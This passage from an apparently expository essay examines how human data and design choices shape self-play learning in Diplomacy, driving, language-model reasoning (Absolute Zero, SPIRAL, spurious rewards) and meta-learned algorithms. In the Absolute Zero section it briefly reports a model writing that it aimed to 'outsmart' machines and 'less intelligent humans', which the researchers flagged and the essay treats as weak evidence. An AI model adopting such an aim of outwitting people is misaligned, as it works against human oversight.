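| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

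SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA's poor result doesn't show that the human-trained agents were simply better. The two DORAs also did badly with each other, although they differed only in their random starting points. Each seems to have learned a way of playing that works well among its own copies and badly elsewhere. In the two-player version, the same training approach was enough to beat the best human players.

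The agent that started from human games was much better suited to opponents who play like people. The comparison does not isolate the effect of starting from human games, because the researchers also stopped self-play from changing the network that proposed the agent's moves. They had found that the agent did best with that network fixed.

### Adding a penalty for departing from human play

If human games provide only a starting point, self-play can gradually overwrite the conventions in them. Human regularisation applies a penalty throughout training instead. Researchers first train a model τ to predict human moves, then have the agent maximise

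reward − λ · D(π‖τ), where D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

The sum is over the possible actions a, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent's probabilities equal the human model's. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the agent learns by ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, it just imitates people.

Suppose a slightly unreliable model predicts that drivers keep left 90 per cent of the time, and λ is 0.1. Driving among copies of itself, an agent that always keeps left gets 1 − 0.1 × log(1/0.9), or about 0.99, while one that always keeps right gets 1 − 0.1 × log(1/0.1), or about 0.77. An agent that starts with no preference now learns to keep left. It also keeps left more consistently than the model predicts, because driving on the right a tenth of the time would cause collisions.

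A small penalty can therefore decide between equally good options while still letting the agent drop a habit that greatly reduces its reward. But the agent earns its training reward by playing with copies of itself. If the copies do much better after dropping a convention together, the agent may drop it too, even though people will keep using it.

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by using several values of λ. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as staying fairly close to human play, but its own play can deviate more. They tested it in 200 games of no-press Diplomacy with 62 human participants. Each game had one bot and six people, who knew a bot was present but not which player it was.

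Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent, and ranked first and third among the 43 human and computer players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. Each bot played only 50 games, so the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

Their tests among bots help separate the effect of the penalty from that of starting with human games. In a mixed population of bots, DORA scored 13 per cent, and a version whose networks started from human games but then trained without the penalty scored 15 per cent. The two versions of Diplodocus, which used the penalty, scored 28 and 29 per cent. All of these agents used the same network architecture. As self-play went on, the agents without the penalty also became worse at predicting human moves. AlphaStar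 had used a similar penalty in StarCraft II, mainly to help it find good strategies, whereas in Diplomacy the penalty mainly keeps the agent's conventions compatible with those of human players.

### Driving among recorded people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea to traffic in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching a destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The human model came from just 30 minutes of recorded driving. The penalty used the divergence with its arguments swapped, D(τ‖π), which mainly punishes an agent for giving a low probability to actions people often take.

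The researchers then tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes, first with copies controlling every car and then with one agent among cars that replayed recorded human driving.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Reached the goal among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

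The self-play agent's collision rate tripled when it drove among recorded people instead of copies of itself, while the penalised agent's rate roughly doubled. The penalised agent collided about as often as the imitator but reached its goal far more often. It also avoided some of the faults in its human data. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions, more than 12 per cent of the cars left the road because the recordings were noisy, but the penalised agents left it only 2 to 4 per cent of the time in the training scenes.

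This experiment used a slow simulator and only 200 training scenes, so more self-play might have closed the gap without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They counted collisions that the agent caused among recorded drivers:

| Human driving in the training data | Collisions caused by the agent |
|---|---|
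| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% |

A great deal of self-play produced a fairly safe driver, but adding half an hour of recorded human driving cut its collisions by two thirds, and further data made little difference. SMART, a leading imitation method, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes after training on 52 days of human driving. Copies of SMART collided with each other in 6.1 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.2 per cent for the self-play agent with 30 minutes of human data. Half an hour seems to be enough because the agent learns to drive through self-play, and the recordings only have to influence how it drives.

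The human data also made the agents slower and more considerate. They kept longer distances, gave way at junctions, and took 64 steps on average to finish a scene instead of 38. Among the collisions the agents caused, the share with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the haste of the pure self-play agents to discounting, a routine choice in reinforcement learning that had an unintended effect on how the agents drove.

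Despite this improvement, the share of agents that left the road when driving among recorded drivers rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent with 30 minutes of data. In the 200 hardest scenes, the penalised agents caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time. A more basic limitation is that recorded drivers can't respond to the agents by braking, hesitating or waving someone through. The researchers also used simulated drivers that react by fixed rules, but nobody has yet tested these agents with live people, who might adapt to them as the Overcooked players did.

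Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms in Gigaflow, the driving system trained without human examples. Its designers needed these, along with several kinds of randomisation, to get natural and cautious driving. Half an hour of recordings of human driving achieved a similar result with a reward that covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The relocation argument fits this case well, because designers who left out the human examples had to describe acceptable driving in the reward. Much of what they described was part of the task, however, since a car that shares the road with people has to drive in a way they can predict.

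## Language models that train against themselves

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their drivers mainly by self-play and added half an hour of human examples. Language models are trained in the opposite proportions. They first learn from an enormous amount of human text, and self-play is a short final stage. Many researchers in the field still describe their method as learning from "zero data".

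### Absolute Zero

Developers often train language models to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People collect problems with known answers, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards the model if the answer is correct. Nobody has to write worked solutions, but people still supply the questions and answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to remove the need for those too, by having the model write its own questions and running Python code to work out the answers.

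Each task consists of a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). One language model acts as both proposer and solver, in a repeated cycle:

1. *Proposing.* The model reads six programs from earlier rounds, with an instruction to write a different one. It then writes a new program and an input for it.
2. *Checking.* Python runs the program twice. If the program fails, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs, the system discards it. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
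3. *Solving.* The model sees part of the task and has to work out the rest.
4. *Rewarding.* The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on how hard the task was.
5. *Updating.* Both rewards change the parameters of the same model.

To measure difficulty, the solver attempts a task eight times. If r is the share of correct attempts, the proposer gets

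1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver gets right twice in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Impossible and trivial tasks earn nothing. The proposer therefore earns the most from hard tasks that the solver sometimes solves, much as an equally strong opponent keeps a Go program's games challenging.

In one task, the program finds the longest run of neighbouring numbers in a list that contains at most k different values. Given the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and k = 2, the solver follows the program step by step. The run grows to cover the first four numbers. The next number, 3, adds a third value, so the program drops numbers from the front until only two values remain. No later run is longer than three, and the solver correctly answers 4.

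Zhao and colleagues call this type of task deduction. In abduction, the solver gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. For an output of 4, a list of four fives with k = 1 would work. In induction, the solver gets some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't been given.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests. The average of the two final scores, 50.4, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected. Three of the four models trained on human mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, from 41.6 to 45.8, but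 Absolute Zero improved in mathematics after training only on code.

### Where similar systems get their tasks and rewards

| System | Source of the tasks | Source of the reward | Starting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Rules of the game | Random |
| Absolute Zero | Programs the model writes | Running the programs | Pretrained |
| R-Zero | Questions a model writes | The models themselves | Pretrained |
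| SPIRAL | Three games that people chose | Rules of the games | Pretrained |

R-Zero, also from 2025, trains a challenger that sets questions and a solver that answers them. *LongZero* (2026) contrasts R-Zero, which relies on these two models for verification, with Absolute Zero, which relies on running code. R-Zero's two models may therefore confirm each other's mistakes. KataGo kept a blind spot even though the rules of Go scored all its games exactly, and models without an outside score seem more exposed to blind spots.

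*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AlphaZero. A language model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker, and a simple negotiation game, and was rewarded only for the result of each game. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, another Alibaba model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 across eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score only to 39.7.

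Noughts and crosses can't teach a model algebra, so any algebra the model used in the tests must have come from its earlier training. The games can only have changed how well it used that knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games encouraged habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the earlier training was essential to the result.

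More papers have continued to adopt the "zero data" label. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that also process images. One copy of the model proposes a picture, another writes code to draw it, and a third answers questions about it. *G-Zero* (2026) extends the label to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

### What is left of the claim

Unlike AlphaZero, Absolute Zero begins with a pretrained language model. The first step of its published procedure gives the model a page of English instructions asking for a Python program that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning". A network with random parameters couldn't follow the instructions or write a program that runs.

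Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning stage used no questions or answers from people, which is useful because good problems are expensive to collect. Zhao and colleagues also describe the system as "trained entirely without external data", but this is true only if pretraining doesn't count as training. By that standard, the original AlphaGo's self-play stage also used no human data, even though the program had already learned from human games. Absolute Zero resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaZero because its self-play also began after it had learned from human data.

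Traces of human text are easy to find in the model's output. The program in the worked example handles numbers, but its variables have names like "char_freq", short for character frequency. The same problem is a common programming exercise with strings, so the model probably adapted a version it had seen in pretraining. In another solution, the model switches to Chinese midway through an English sentence. It also writes comments in its programs. Python ignores these comments, but they may help the model plan.

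A version that started from Meta's Llama 3.1 once introduced a puzzle by writing that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend human oversight. The instructions had asked for a difficult puzzle, and neither they nor Python explain the aim of outsmarting humans. The phrase presumably came from human writing about machines, which would make it a human habit of expression that self-play failed to remove. However, one sentence is poor evidence of what the model would do.

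### Changing the starting model

If pretraining matters as much as this suggests, the same self-play procedure should produce different results from different starting models. Zhao and colleagues ran one procedure, with the same settings, on several models. The table shows averages over the coding and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
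| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Llama gained less than half as much as the Qwen model of similar size. The two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models started with almost the same scores, but the one with more training on code gained considerably more. Size also matters, since the largest coding model gained the most. Llama improved by only 4.5 points when other researchers trained it on human mathematics problems, so its small gain isn't specific to self-play.

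These models differ in many ways, so the table can't show which difference matters. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about three billion parameters, in the same way for 250 steps. Both scored similarly low at first, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

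Qwen's answers already contained more of four habits than Llama's: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. When the researchers gave Llama worked examples containing these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen. Examples with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless symbols left Llama at roughly 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone didn't help.

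Gandhi and colleagues also changed the pretraining. They selected mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, and others in which the habits were rare. Another language model rewrote both sets in the same format, and each came to 8.3 million tokens (words or parts of words). Llama matched Qwen's improvement in reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after the same amount of pretraining on the other set.

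This is a good substitution test because the two versions of Llama differed mainly in the habits in their pretraining text. It shows that pretraining text can determine how much a model learns from later trial and error. But it covers only one puzzle and two small models, and the training used a verified reward rather than self-play.

The study is also clearer evidence that human skill survives training than that human bias does. Checking a sum helps to solve Countdown, so the habit of checking isn't a bias under the definition used for Go. After Llama had learned all four habits from examples, further training made it check its work and change approach more often, but set intermediate goals and work backwards less often. A model can therefore drop human habits that don't earn reward, as AlphaGo Zero dropped a standard corner sequence, but it may struggle to develop useful habits that are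 missing from the text it first learned from.

### Random rewards that improve some models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the same questions with different rewards, then measured its accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
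|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, random and wrong rewards usually had little effect or made the models worse. The questions and rewards were the same, so the difference had to come from the models.

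Training on random rewards can strengthen whatever a language model already tended to do. Such rewards encourage and discourage every habit equally often, but Shao and colleagues argued in a 2026 revision that the effects don't cancel out, because of a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. Once a probability has risen that far, rewards that would raise it further have no effect, but those that would lower it still do. The reverse applies once it has fallen that far. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it above 1. It can reach only the lower limit, where further decreases are blocked, so on average clipping pushes it up.

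In this case, the tendency was to write Python while solving mathematics problems, without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. With random or wrong rewards, the share rose to about 90 per cent or more. A simple calculation suggests that this was only part of the cause. The original accuracy was

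0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4 per cent.

If the share of answers with code rose to 90 per cent, and answers with and without code stayed as accurate as before, overall accuracy would be 57.6 per cent, a gain of 8.2 points rather than 21.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama also benefited from such rewards on two logic tasks where it almost never used code.

Memorization could explain some of the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the pretraining text contained the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. The gains from random and wrong rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' pretraining.

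*Checking the Checkers* also describes a third explanation, that the clipping effect is too small and the strength of the starting model matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. The review leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different models and settings. The training questions seem to matter too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards did little to improve Qwen2.5-Math's performance on MATH problems when its training prompts were general conversations instead of mathematics questions.

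The size of the gains is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and argue that the papers understate the models' starting scores. Tests by Zhao and colleagues support this. In them, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.2 per cent on MATH-500, almost 15 points above the 49.4 per cent reported in *Spurious Rewards*. From that higher starting score, random rewards would have added 6.6 points. Zhao and colleagues tested the model differently from *Spurious Rewards*, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the improvement came from learning to answer in the expected way.

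This is a reason to be cautious about Absolute Zero, which did best with models from the same family. Its rewards were correct, though, and its gains extend to AIME 2025. Judging by the scores, the 14-billion-parameter coding model went from solving none of that competition's 30 problems to solving six. The seven-billion-parameter coding model went from one to three, which could easily be luck.

### New abilities or existing ones

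These results have contributed to a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues, including Zhao, argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and found that the original models could already produce the reasoning used by the trained ones.

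The argument depends on giving the original model many attempts. Suppose it solves a problem 2 per cent of the time. It will probably fail if it tries once, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

If training raises the success rate from 2 to 50 per cent, the model looks far better on a single attempt, although it could already solve the problem before training. Yue and colleagues also report that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training continues, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers can add new ways of reasoning. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning made the most successful patterns of reasoning more frequent.

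The distinction between existing and new abilities is less sharp than it sounds. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, just as AlphaZero's random network gave some probability to every legal move. The untrained network could therefore have played a brilliant game of chess, but the chance of picking 40 particular moves at random, each from 30 options, is about 1 in 10⁵⁹. Nobody would say that network already had AlphaZero's skill. A more useful test is whether the original model could find the answer in a realistic number of attempts.

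AlphaZero improved far beyond its initial play because every improvement let it produce better games to learn from. Language models might also move beyond their initial abilities if they train on problems in a suitable order. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends this possibility against Yue and colleagues. Absolute Zero's proposer is meant to provide such an order by writing harder tasks as the solver improves. But Zhao and colleagues compared average scores, which can't show whether their model solved problems that were previously out of reach.

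The amount of training may also matter. Shao and colleagues support the sharpening view only for the amounts of computation typical of open research projects. The experiments in this dispute can't rule out that much longer training adds abilities, and most of them use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

### The task types, the language and the instructions

Pretraining is the largest human contribution to these systems, but human design choices in Absolute Zero also affected what the model learned. When Zhao and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on deduction, abduction and induction tasks, its average score rose by 7.0 points. When they used deduction tasks alone, it rose by only 3.5. They also tried a fourth type of task, predicting which error a program would produce, but dropped it because it made no noticeable difference to the test scores.

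In another run, the model proposed problems when asked but got no reward for good ones, and it still gained 5.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from solving problems the model could already write, and learning to propose better ones added comparatively little. This weakens the comparison with AlphaZero, whose opponent had to improve for training to work.

The instructions contain human opinions about what makes a good problem. They call for something like an IQ test and suggest techniques and data structures such as recursion, trees and graphs. The proposer doesn't have to use them, but the list may still influence a model trained on programming textbooks. Researchers could test this by removing the list and comparing the resulting programs.

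Python and the checker also restrict what the model can practise. Zhao and colleagues exclude programs with random results because their answers are harder to verify. Questions about history or ethics don't fit the format. These limits are largely part of the task if the goal is a better Python programmer, but training general reasoning this way assumes that skill with small, exact programs will carry over to other subjects. The results in mathematics support that assumption to some extent.

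Later work suggests self-play has limits. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, reports that earlier methods without training data often do worse on open-domain questions, and attributes this to a lack of varied data and tool access. The programs Absolute Zero generated became more varied and complex during training, so self-play doesn't always narrow the tasks. However, its smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger ones continued to improve. An early version of SPIRAL failed after 200 steps, when the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues prevented this by comparing each result with the average for the same game and side.

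### Starting from random parameters

A fairer test of learning without human data would start a language model from random parameters. It would need a formal language, in which a program can check every statement. It couldn't use tests written in English, such as MATH-500, because a model that had never been trained on English would fail them however well it reasoned.

The main difficulty in training without human text would be getting started. AlphaZero could start from random play, but random characters almost never form a working Python program, so the learner would have no correct answers to learn from. Designers could choose a simpler language in which most sequences of symbols form a valid program, but they would then be supplying more of the environment themselves to avoid using human text.

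The closest published work that Zhao and colleagues discuss is Minimo, a 2024 system for formal mathematics that uses reinforcement learning to train one agent to propose conjectures and another to prove them. Running a similar method twice, once from random parameters and once from a pretrained model, would separate the effect of human text from that of self-play. If both versions came to prove the same theorems, pretraining would have saved time without determining the result. If they developed different kinds of mathematics, researchers could ask which of the pretrained version's tendencies came from people and which came from the formal system.

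## Whether the remaining human choices can be learned too

A language model that started from random parameters would not depend on human text, but people would still choose its formal language, its learning method and its measure of success. Advocates of self-play reply, reasonably, that a program may later learn whatever people now choose by hand. Since AlphaZero, Silver has co-written papers in which learned versions replace the rules used in the search, the agent's tuned settings and the learning method itself. If this can continue, the relocation argument describes a stage in the development of self-play, not a permanent limit on it.

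### Looking ahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. In Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, DeepMind's researchers describe MuZero, which does all three with a model that it learns. The model consists of three functions:

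s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far, such as the latest board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, a, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward, r. The function f produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies g three times, without setting up a board.

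For training, the program takes a position from a game it has played and follows the next five moves in its model. At each of these steps it compares its predictions with what happened in the game. In board games the loss is AlphaZero's loss, added up over the steps:

l = Σₖ [(zₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ)² − πₜ₊ₖ · log pᵏ] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to 5.

Under this formula, the hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict the winner and the result of the search, so it need not resemble a chess position.

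MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Although it trained with about a tenth of a second per move, its learned model also worked in much deeper searches. In Go, it matched a search that used the true rules when both had ten seconds per move. The same method set a new record on 57 Atari video games. In Atari, however, more search stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. A learned model can thus add errors that the true rules would not contain.

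"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true of the search but not of the training as a whole. MuZero plays its training games in a simulator that enforces the rules and provides the result. The simulator also lists the legal moves in the current position, though not in the later positions that the search explores. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, while AlphaZero's encoding has 4,672 outputs, so the list rules out more than 99 per cent of them. The search soon stops exploring illegal moves in those later positions because none occur in the training games.

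The designers also used their own knowledge of the rules. They encoded each chess move by its starting square, target square and promotion type. They extended the history in the chess input from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, presumably because of the fifty-move rule. Most of the architecture and the search settings came from AlphaZero.

MuZero needs less human input than AlphaZero, but it is hard to find a human bias that it removed, since the rules of chess are part of the task. The comparison with AlphaZero also measured only strength, so it can't show whether learning the rules changed the program's style. MuZero matters to the dispute mainly because it made the method usable where nobody can write the rules down. A hand-written model there could include a false rule, which would be a human error.

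### Settings that adapt during training

Human bias is more likely to be found in an agent's tuned settings, because designers often choose them to suit a particular set of tasks. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) examines four settings commonly used for Atari games. One is reward clipping, which limits every reward to the range −1 to 1 so that games with large and small scores can share the same learning settings.

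Clipping changes the agent's goal. Suppose one route through a game leads to ten coins worth 1 point each and another leads to a chest worth 50. After clipping, the coins are still worth 10 in total, but the chest is worth only 1, so the agent learns to seek frequent rewards rather than large ones. The adaptive alternative rescales the agent's learning targets using a running mean and spread of its returns. This keeps the updates to a manageable size and leaves the chest more valuable than the coins.

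The researchers built an agent with four adaptive components, then put the hand-made versions back one at a time and retrained.

| Hand-made choice | Adaptive replacement | Effect of the replacement on Atari scores |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating every action four times | The agent learns how long to repeat each action | Almost as good |
| A fixed discount factor | Training adjusts the discount factor | Slightly better |
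| Clipping rewards | Rescaling returns by running statistics | Clearly worse overall, much better on some games |
| Small grey images, four at a time | Full-size colour images and a network with memory | Better |

Removing the discount factor worked much worse than learning it. An agent that optimised the undiscounted score did very badly, even though that was the score the researchers measured. The adaptive agent also learned widely different discount factors across games. In some games it learned to look almost 1,000 steps ahead or more, while in others its horizon became shorter, so no single discount factor chosen by a person would have suited them all.

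Hessel and colleagues then trained the adaptive agent and the one with hand-made settings, without retuning either, on 28 tasks in which a simulated body has to move or balance. The adaptive agent did much better on average than the other, and better overall than an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks. The hand-made Atari settings had therefore contained assumptions about Atari.

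Clipping can't have distorted the goal in the new tasks, because their rewards already lay between 0 and 1. So the hand-made agent's disadvantage must have come from its other settings or from the lack of rescaling. The researchers also changed both agents by hand, removing the convolutional layers, since the new observations were not images, and reinterpreting the outputs as continuous movements.

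The adaptive components have settings too, including a learning rate for the discount factor and an upper limit on repeated actions. The same settings worked well on both sets of tasks. This is modest evidence that the settings of an adaptive component need less adjustment than the setting it replaces. The tasks were single-player, though, so the result may not carry over to self-play, where the opponent changes as the agent learns.

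### Learning the learning rule

Adaptive settings don't change the learning rule itself. AlphaZero's designers chose what its network should predict and wrote the loss used to train it. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, can replace such choices with learned ones.

The simplest case is a learning rule with one adjustable number, the step size η. Suppose an agent has a single parameter, θ, and its performance is J = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. If θ starts at 0, the slope of J is 6, and one update moves θ to 6η. Performance is then −(6η − 3)². At η = 0.1, this is −5.76, and its slope with respect to η is 28.8. Because this slope is positive, a larger step would have improved performance more, so meta-learning increases η. The best value is 0.5, which moves θ to 3 in one update.

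*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to a whole learning rule, including what the agent should predict. Although the rule was trained only in toy environments, it performed reasonably on Atari games. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) gave meta-learning less freedom. People supplied a mathematical template that guarantees steady improvement under ideal conditions, and meta-learning filled in one function that controls how far the agent's policy may move in an update. The guarantee is a good reason to keep the human-designed template, which helps without building in any view about the games.

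The most ambitious version so far is DiscoRL. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a large population of agents, each learning in its own environment. A neural network called the meta-network sets the targets towards which every agent adjusts its policy and its predictions, some of which have no meaning at first. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the learning rule is random too. Training then uses estimates of how changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts it to increase them.

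The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two unfamiliar collections of environments. They then added those collections to the training set, discovered a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. Oh and colleagues report that the rules outperformed or competed with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that they worked with larger agents than those used for discovery. Some of the agents' predictions, initially meaningless, came to indicate upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its future actions, although nobody had told the agents to predict either.

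This is strong evidence that people need not write the learning rule. But people still chose the environments, the form of the agents, the information the meta-network receives, and reward as the measure of a good rule. The choice of environments clearly mattered, because the discovered rules improved as the researchers used more environments and more varied ones. Designers made many of these games to entertain people, who tend to like frequent points and visible progress, so a rule discovered on these games might work best on problems that people find enjoyable. That would be an indirect human bias, although the tests on unfamiliar games suggest that it isn't severe.

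It is also unclear how well these rules suit self-play, because their success so far has come from single-agent benchmarks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with a conventional hand-made method and a learned optimiser in cooperative tasks where the partner is learning too. Each update to one agent changes what its partner experiences, and the partner's response then changes what the first agent experiences. This feedback is absent when a rule is discovered in single-player games.

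### Generated environments

If the choice of environments matters so much, the next step is to have a program generate them. POET, a 2019 system, did this with obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It randomly changed existing courses and kept those that were neither trivial nor impossible for the walkers.

A system from 2020 called PAIRED trains the generator as a third player. Li, Li and Varakantham (2023), in *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain how it works. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve each environment. The generator's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

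regret = V(antagonist) − V(protagonist),

where V is the total reward an agent earns. In an impossible maze both agents earn 0, so the regret is 0. In a trivial one both earn 1, and it is 0 again. A maze in which the antagonist earns 0.9 and the protagonist 0.3 gives the generator 0.6. It therefore learns to build mazes that are difficult but solvable, and nobody has to define difficulty. Li and colleagues save the cost of training a separate antagonist by comparing the agent with an earlier copy of itself, which brings the method close to ordinary self-play.

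The generator can only choose from the possibilities that people give it. In the two-legged walking task that Li and colleagues describe, an environment is a list of eight numbers that set the intensity of four kinds of obstacle, so the generator can never add a new kind, such as a ladder. Li and colleagues also want the environments to be varied, so they have to choose how to measure the difference between two of them. Comparing the eight numbers works badly, since a large change in a number may hardly change the course. They chose instead to compare what the agent observes, using a standard measure of similarity.

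Generating the rules at random is much less restrictive. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the DiscoRL method but replaced the human-designed games with neural networks whose parameters were random. In each game the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and a random network determines what each action does. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent follows a randomly chosen strategy, and the other half on a random score for the state it reaches.

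Gaspard discovered a learning rule on 16 such games, then used it to train new agents on those games, four more random games and six designed by people. The rule did better than its untrained version on all 26. It did worse than DQN, the method DeepMind used for its 2015 Atari agent, on most of them, including all six designed by people. On a spacecraft-landing task, agents scored −185 with the untrained rule, 47 with the discovered rule and 188 with DQN. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's average, and the other two did worse than agents using the untrained rule.

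A learning rule can therefore improve at human games without having seen any during its discovery. This is a preliminary substitution test on the environments, with a single discovery run. Disco103 did better on five of the six human-designed games, but it used far more computing power and trained larger agents on images, so the results are not directly comparable.

People also shaped the random games. Gaspard chose their length, the form of the reward and the range within which each parameter could vary. He kept a game only if a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple patterns of play in it, so a human-designed learning rule determined which games the new rule would learn from. All the games give some reward or penalty at every step, and Gaspard suggests that they may therefore teach little about long-term planning. In one of the human-designed tasks, the agent has to swing a jointed arm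 back and forth to build enough momentum to reach its goal. After 500,000 steps, agents with the discovered rule still almost always failed, although four out of five had succeeded by four million. The design of the random games might explain the delay, but so might the short training.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

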